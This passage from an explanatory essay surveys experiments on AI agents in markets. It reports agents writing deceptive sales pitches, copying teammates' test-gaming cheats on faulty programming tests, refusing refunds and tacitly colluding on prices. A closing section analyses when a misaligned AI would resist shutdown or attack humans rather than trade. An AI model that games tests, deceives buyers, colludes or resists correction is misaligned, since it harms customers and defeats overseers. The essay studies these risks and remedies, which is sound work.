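| None | 5,707 | 5,425 |
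| 10 per cent | 4,756 | 5,425 |
| 30 per cent (used in the tournament) | 2,854 | 5,425 |
| 50 per cent | 951 | 5,425 |

Without moderation, harmful memes would have earned slightly more on average. Harmless agents won because the platform punished harm, much as fines can make pollution unprofitable. A profit-maximiser that knew the rewards would have posted no harmful memes, so the agents that posted them lost points through bad judgement. The agents knew about the 30 per cent chance of removal but not the exact size of the penalty. The top three were also among the most capable models in the test, so part of their lead probably came from skill.

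Punishment did little to correct the agents' mistakes. When the researchers raised the chance of removal to 50 per cent and told the agents, harmful choices did not fall. In the tournament, agents chose harmful memes 63 per cent of the time after a removal and 35 per cent after a round without one. The agents that posted the most harmful memes also had the most posts removed, so the difference does not prove that removals encouraged harm. But it suggests that current agents may respond less to the risk of getting caught than the theory of far-sighted self-interest assumes.

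### Training for success

An agent may also become less honest because its developer rewards whatever sells. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. An audience of 20 simulated people compared two versions of each and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In one variant, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

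The table gives the results for that variant. A trained model competed against its untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Model and task | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
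| Qwen, sales | 50.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Llama, elections | 54.9 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Llama, social media | 52.4 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also liked the new pitches, saying in 520 of 925 comparisons that the trained Llama's description would make them more likely to buy.

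However, deception cannot explain most of the extra sales. Training Llama added about 3 deceptive pitches per 1,000 but about 59 wins per 1,000. Even if every added deceptive pitch had turned a loss into a win, deception would explain only about a twentieth of the improvement, unless the checker missed many false claims. Qwen's pitches also became more deceptive while its sales hardly changed, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

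So the training made deception more common without showing that deception was profitable. The audience saw each pitch once and never received the product, so a false claim could not hurt the seller later. A developer that trained on repeat purchases or returned goods might get a more honest agent, provided customers could discover the false claims.

### How reliably models behave morally

These experiments also raise the question of whether an owner who wants a moral agent can get one. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 in repeated games in which the moral choice always cost money. In one game, the agent ran an AI company and could train its model on data that violated users' privacy. If only one of two rivals did this, it won 75 per cent of the users.

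No model was consistently moral. GPT-4o-mini made the moral choice most often, 76.3 per cent of the time, and Qwen-3-235B least often, at 7.9 per cent. All nine behaved less morally when low earnings could end the game early. Most were more likely to report honestly to a business partner than to protect users' privacy. But the partner was a colleague, while the other company in the privacy game was a competitor, so the models may have responded to that difference rather than to who would be harmed.

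The more moral models earned much less. GPT-4o-mini got 24.4 per cent of the way from the worst possible payoff to the best, and Qwen got 91.5 per cent. But we can learn little about markets from this, because most opponents followed a fixed strategy, cheating or cooperating whatever the agent did, and nobody could leave. The moral choice was also the less profitable one in every round, so a model's payoff score is almost exactly 100 minus its morality score.

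### Honest agents among cheats

An agent that behaves well alone may not behave well among other agents. In Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, AI agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

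When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained only honest work, 4 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent when it contained an act of cheating that the system had accepted.

Approval explains part of this effect. Agents copied the same cheat 68 per cent of the time when a note said an audit had reversed its acceptance, and 96 per cent of the time otherwise. But a cheat can also spread because other agents learn from it how to cheat. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw one copied it.

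Honest agents could limit cheating by warning their teammates early. When a team had one cheater and nobody gave a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated even after a warning.

This weakens the case for certifying agents by testing them one at a time. An agent that almost never cheats alone might pass the test and then be put in a market where cheating looks normal. But the cheating may not last. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh copy took over with only written notes. An owner might therefore be able to restore an agent's honesty by restarting it.

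Some models resist cheating better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But the same model lied to suppliers and refused refunds in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, so its honesty in programming did not extend to trade. Vaid's agents also had no customers to lose, and their honest code could never pass every test, so they had a stronger temptation to cheat than most sellers do.

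### What buyers could do

The four experiments with buyers or an audience gave them few ways to reward an honest seller.

| Experiment | Could buyers leave? | Could they remember a seller? | What could they verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlei and Meub | Yes | In half the longer markets, from their own dealings only | In half the longer markets, which treatment they received |
| Lu and colleagues | Yes | No | Nothing was hidden |
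| Sakib and colleagues (tournament) | No | No | Nothing, though moderators removed some harmful posts |
| El and Zou | No, they had to choose one of two messages | No | Nothing |

Cheated buyers could not warn others in any of these markets. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that a market can include such warnings. On its simulated platform, AI workers bid for jobs, and each has a public rating based on its past performance. The platform scores each bid by multiplying the worker's rating, raised to the power 0.6, by the ratio of the client's budget to the worker's price, raised to the power 0.4. A worker with a 10 per cent better rating can therefore charge about 15 per cent more and get the same score. But the researchers compared the workers' strategies and skills, not their honesty. A future experiment could add selfish and moral workers to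 such a market to measure how much business workers lose by cheating.

To test whether buyers would trust a moral agent with no track record, researchers would also have to show buyers the agent's objective. Erlei ran an experiment of this kind with people in 2025. According to Erlei and Meub, human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI whose objective customers could read. When customers could not see the objective, they trusted AI experts less than human ones.

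## How an amoral agent could dominate without being trusted

A bad reputation hurts an agent only if people who distrust it can go elsewhere and its owner minds losing them. An amoral agent could therefore do well even in a market where everyone knows it is amoral. Its owner may want an agent that cheats. The agent may keep prices high along with other sellers, so customers find no better offer. Or it may become strong enough to take what it would otherwise have to buy.

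### Owners who prefer a vague instruction

Some people who would not lie for money themselves will let a machine lie for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw ten private die rolls, reported the results and received 1 cent per point reported. An honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who reports ten sixes earns 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report them.

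| How the participant handled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | About 95 per cent |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75 per cent |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50 per cent |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 per cent |

A second experiment let participants choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. The researchers' explanation is that people like to think of themselves as honest. Someone writing rules has to tell the machine to change a 1 to a 6, while someone turning a dial towards profit can let the machine do it without giving that instruction.

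Owners of trading agents will usually give instructions that resemble the dial. An owner who would never write "refuse valid refunds" might still tell the kitchen reseller to make as much money as possible, and the agent might then refuse them anyway.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die test, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents, but in a similar test about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from machines.

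The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. AI models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax test and 95 per cent in the die test. If 15 in every 100 owners asked for full cheating, human agents would carry out 4 to 6 of those requests and AI models 9 to 14. The models dated from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may refuse more often, though several withheld refunds in the vending machine simulation without being told to.

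In another experiment, participants saw agents' past reports before choosing one. They preferred agents whose past reports were dishonest, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

People can also want a selfish agent without wanting to cheat anybody. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, and liked the idea of other people buying them. But they preferred a car that protected its passengers for themselves. These were survey answers about rare accidents, so they may not predict what people buy. Owners of trading agents face a similar choice, though, since each gains if everyone else's agent is scrupulous and their own puts its owner first.

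An owner who cares only about money will choose a dishonest agent if it brings in more than the owner expects to lose through it. The die test leaves out most of those losses, because it has no customers who could leave and no regulator. In a real market, owners would have most reason to want a dishonest agent where its victims cannot leave, never find out, or were never customers.

### Who pays when the agent cheats

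The law can make dishonest agents less attractive if it holds their owners liable even when the owners' instructions were vague. It already does this for some claims. For example, the customer with the broken grinder has a contract with the business, so the business owes her $40 whatever its agent intended.

Criminal penalties usually depend on what a person knew or meant to do. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, discussed AI pricing in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*. He argued that the intent still belongs to the people who choose to use such a system and rely on it, and warned companies that "The model did it" would not count as compliance. But he also said that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. An owner who asks for profit and never reads the agent's messages may know very little, and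 the die test produced the most cheating under this kind of instruction.

Suppose an agent's lies earn its owner $1,000 a month, and each month there is a 2 per cent chance that a regulator traces them. A penalty of more than $50,000 would make the lies unprofitable. If half of the owners escape the penalty by showing that they did not know about the lies, it has to exceed $100,000. Holding owners responsible for failing to check their agents would remove the advantage of not knowing.

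Software may also make cheating easier to trace. Glad noted that automated bids and queries to a language model leave records, and that many engineers and sales staff may know how a pricing tool works. In January 2026, his division announced its first whistleblower reward, $1 million for information about bid-rigging in online car auctions. A business run entirely by agents would have fewer employees who could report cheating, although its software suppliers would still have some who could.

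Another approach is to constrain the agent itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design agents to refuse illegal acts even when their owners order them. If every developer did so, no owner would lose business by using a law-abiding agent. But it is hard to make agents refuse reliably. Köbis and colleagues found that an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a general reminder about honesty. Nobody can write such a ban for every deal an agent might make. Owners may also be able to modify models they run on their own computers.

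A law-following agent could still do anything legal that makes money. That may include keeping prices high without agreeing to do so with a competitor.

### How programs learn to keep prices high

Antitrust law mostly targets agreements between competitors. But two sellers may keep their prices high without an agreement because each expects the other to respond to a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion.

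Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that fairly simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning:

1. The program keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge after each recent combination of its own and its rival's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest score, but sometimes tries another at random.
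3. After each round, it updates the score of the price it charged.

The update is

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit now + d × best score available next)

where a sets how fast the program learns and d is the discount factor. Because the score includes what is likely to happen next, a price cut that brings in a large profit today can still get a low score if the rival responds by cutting its own price.

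The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. After a price cut, they charged less for a while and then gradually returned to the old price. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be impractical for most real businesses. Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed pairs of GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 rounds. The agents had access to past prices and their own sales, and could leave notes for themselves. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

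Fear of a price war was part of the reason. The researchers reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more than it had the first time.

The researchers repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The two sellers made about 43 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought them. Asking a model about its intentions may not reveal this tendency, since GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a user into collusion.

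Something similar can happen in financial markets. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, reported on a simulation by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and a colleague. Some of their trading agents held back until a large price swing, then traded aggressively, which worked like the threat of a price war. Others permanently gave up aggressive strategies after a bad result. Both groups earned more than they would have under competition, but only the first did anything like enforcing a cartel.

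### A cartel rewards loyalty to the wrong people

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studied markets with four AI sellers, using the cheapest models from four providers. The figures below follow from Lee's demand formula.

| Prices | Profit per seller, per round |
|---|---|
| All four charge the competitive price, 1.33 | 0.08 |
| All four charge the monopoly price, 2.05 | 0.20 |
| One cuts its price to 1.61 and three stay at 2.05 | 0.36 for the one, 0.10 for each of the others |

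A seller that undercuts the cartel price gains about 0.15 once, but loses about 0.12 in every later round if the others return to the competitive price for good. The cut is therefore unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.56. A far-sighted profit-maximiser would keep to the cartel price for the same reason that it would trade honestly and refund a regular customer, which is that the later profits are worth more than the immediate gain.

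A moral agent would refuse to join a cartel, but Gauthier's constrained maximisers could make excellent members, because they keep their word to one another and customers are not party to the agreement.

Staying out of collusion can be profitable, as with the bottled water in the vending machine example. A moral seller charging 1.61 earns more than three times as much as each of the three sellers charging 2.05. If they respond by cutting their prices to 1.33, it can match them and earn as much as they do. Collusion therefore gives amoral sellers an advantage over moral ones only if the moral sellers are absent, cannot get enough stock, or cannot reach the customers.

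Lee's experiments support part of this reasoning. Each market ran for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of models. The table shows the share of the extra profit from perfect collusion that the sellers captured.

| Models running the four sellers | Share captured, on average |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79 per cent |
| Four Gemini | 72 per cent |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 per cent |
| Four GPT | Less than nothing |
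| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92 per cent |
| One of each | 2 per cent |

The GPT sellers did badly even though they did not compete. Their average price of 2.62 was so far above the monopoly price that it drove customers away. Of the three models that did collude, Gemini set the highest prices in mixed markets and earned the least, because its rivals charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude answered a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five, so a seller willing to charge less could have taken much of their business.

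### What breaks up tacit collusion

More sellers and greater differences between them often bring prices down. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both factors in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two far-sighted agents | 22 per cent |
| One far-sighted and one short-sighted | 10 per cent |
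| Two far-sighted, one with less market data | 7 per cent |
| Three far-sighted | 36 per cent |
| Four far-sighted | 11 per cent |
| Five far-sighted | 3 per cent |

The short-sighted agent unexpectedly helps customers here, because it cuts its price without accounting for the risk of a price war. The competitive price is normally lower when there are more sellers, so the same price counts as a larger increase over it, which would explain the jump with three sellers.

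Neither remedy is reliable. In Lee's experiments, four Claude sellers came close to monopoly profit, and mixing Gemini with Claude made collusion stronger. Overall, markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive than markets where every seller used the same model.

Owners could also unintentionally make the problem worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose instructions researchers repeatedly adjusted to raise profit. The agents learned a more stable form of tacit collusion, which carried over to new markets.

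*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three ways of stopping two agents from colluding. Without intervention, their average price was 57 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A warning in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 24 per cent. Deducting damages that grew the longer they overcharged from their profits reduced it to 8 per cent. Adding a third seller that set random prices near the two-seller competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the three-seller competitive level. The test used one model and only seven runs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

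The ranking is consistent with another experiment. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) found that outside enforcement reduced collusion between language models, but banning it in their instructions did not.

Garra's damages worked without any proof that the agents had agreed, but real enforcers often need such proof. According to Glad, algorithmic pricing cases depend on whether the competitors agreed with each other. In December 2024, a court in Seattle let a claim against the software company Yardi go ahead. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement between the hotels.

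Enforcers have a clearer case when competitors share private data. In November 2025, the Justice Department reached a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data that is at least 12 months old, cannot report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. These limits may help against agents that rely on fresh data about their rivals. They would do little against sellers that read each other's prices on public websites and learn to keep prices high. New sellers and penalties based on prices are more promising remedies in that case.

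### An agent that no longer needs to trade

An agent also needs people's trust less when they have no choice but to deal with it. If the reseller owned the only marketplace for used kitchen equipment, restaurants would have to accept its terms, much as suppliers accepted the department stores' deductions. A more powerful agent might not need to trade at all. Barnett argued that an AI with strange goals would earn its money lawfully, but on the assumption that it needed other people's goods and consent.

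In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein analyse when an AI would choose trade over force. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours, and treat humanity and the AIs as two players, each able to attack the other or leave it alone.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer that discovers the AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist or strike first, which gives humans more reason to act quickly. The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

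Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to shut the AI down would not solve the problem. People could break the promise once they had the chance, and humans would lose roughly as much from keeping it as the AI would gain. A contract for peace would not work either, because a successful attack would leave nobody able to sue.

They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. An AI could then trade a cancer treatment for computing time, for instance, and a court could enforce the deal. Each trade is small enough for ordinary law to handle and leaves both sides better off. If enough such trades are still to come, both sides would lose more by fighting than they could win.

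Whether an AI would attack depends on its chance of success and on how much it would gain from attacking or from trading peacefully. As a simplified example, suppose a successful attack would bring it resources worth 300 and a failed one would leave it with nothing. Peaceful trade would bring it 10 a year, starting now, which is worth 200 to it today at an annual discount factor of 0.95. It will then attack only if its chance of success is above two-thirds.

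| Value of trade to the AI, per year | Value of all future trade today | Chance of success above which it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 100 | 33 per cent |
| 1 | 20 | 7 per cent |

An AI can therefore become dangerous by getting stronger or by needing less from others. Both could happen together, since an agent that can design its own chips or run its own factories is more powerful and needs to buy less.

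Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. Their argument excludes what they call high-power systems, which could reliably overpower humanity and "may simply not need anything from humans". It covers the wide range of systems between those and today's, which they think humans can still switch off.

They also expect that range to last longer than many people assume, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour doing research and could finish a bookkeeping task in one minute, while a human would need an hour. That minute costs the AI about $17 of research income. It gains by hiring the human for less than that, even though it is far better at bookkeeping.

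If the AI can start another copy of itself to do the books for 10 cents' worth of computing, it will pay the human no more than 10 cents for the job. Comparative advantage therefore protects human income only while computing power is so scarce that giving any task to a copy would displace more valuable work. It also does not stop a strong agent from taking what it would otherwise buy.

Others might stop such an agent before it became strong enough, but whether this prospect deters it depends on how much it gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another, but a real agent would face many companies, governments and rival agents, each of which might be its next victim. They could cut off its electricity, freeze its accounts or refuse to deal with it. Suppose the AI in the example has an 80 per cent chance of defeating one opponent but a 40 per cent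 chance against a coalition. If trade is worth 10 a year to it, the coalition deters it. If trade is worth 1 a year, it attacks anyway, because 40 per cent is well above the 7 per cent threshold.

A coalition also has to form in time. Its members must notice that the agent is becoming dangerous, and each must expect the others to act. Similarly, a Maghribi merchant had little reason to shun a cheat unless he expected other merchants to do the same. The agent could offer each potential member a good deal to stay out, and rival agents might decide that joining it would be more profitable than opposing it.

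Law could help with the problem of expectations. Salib and Goldstein note that legal rules coordinate millions of people who act independently, even when nobody can force them all to comply. If the rules already specify when to disconnect an agent, banks and data centres do not have to negotiate a response while the agent grows stronger. But the rules help only if those institutions still control the accounts and machines the agent needs.
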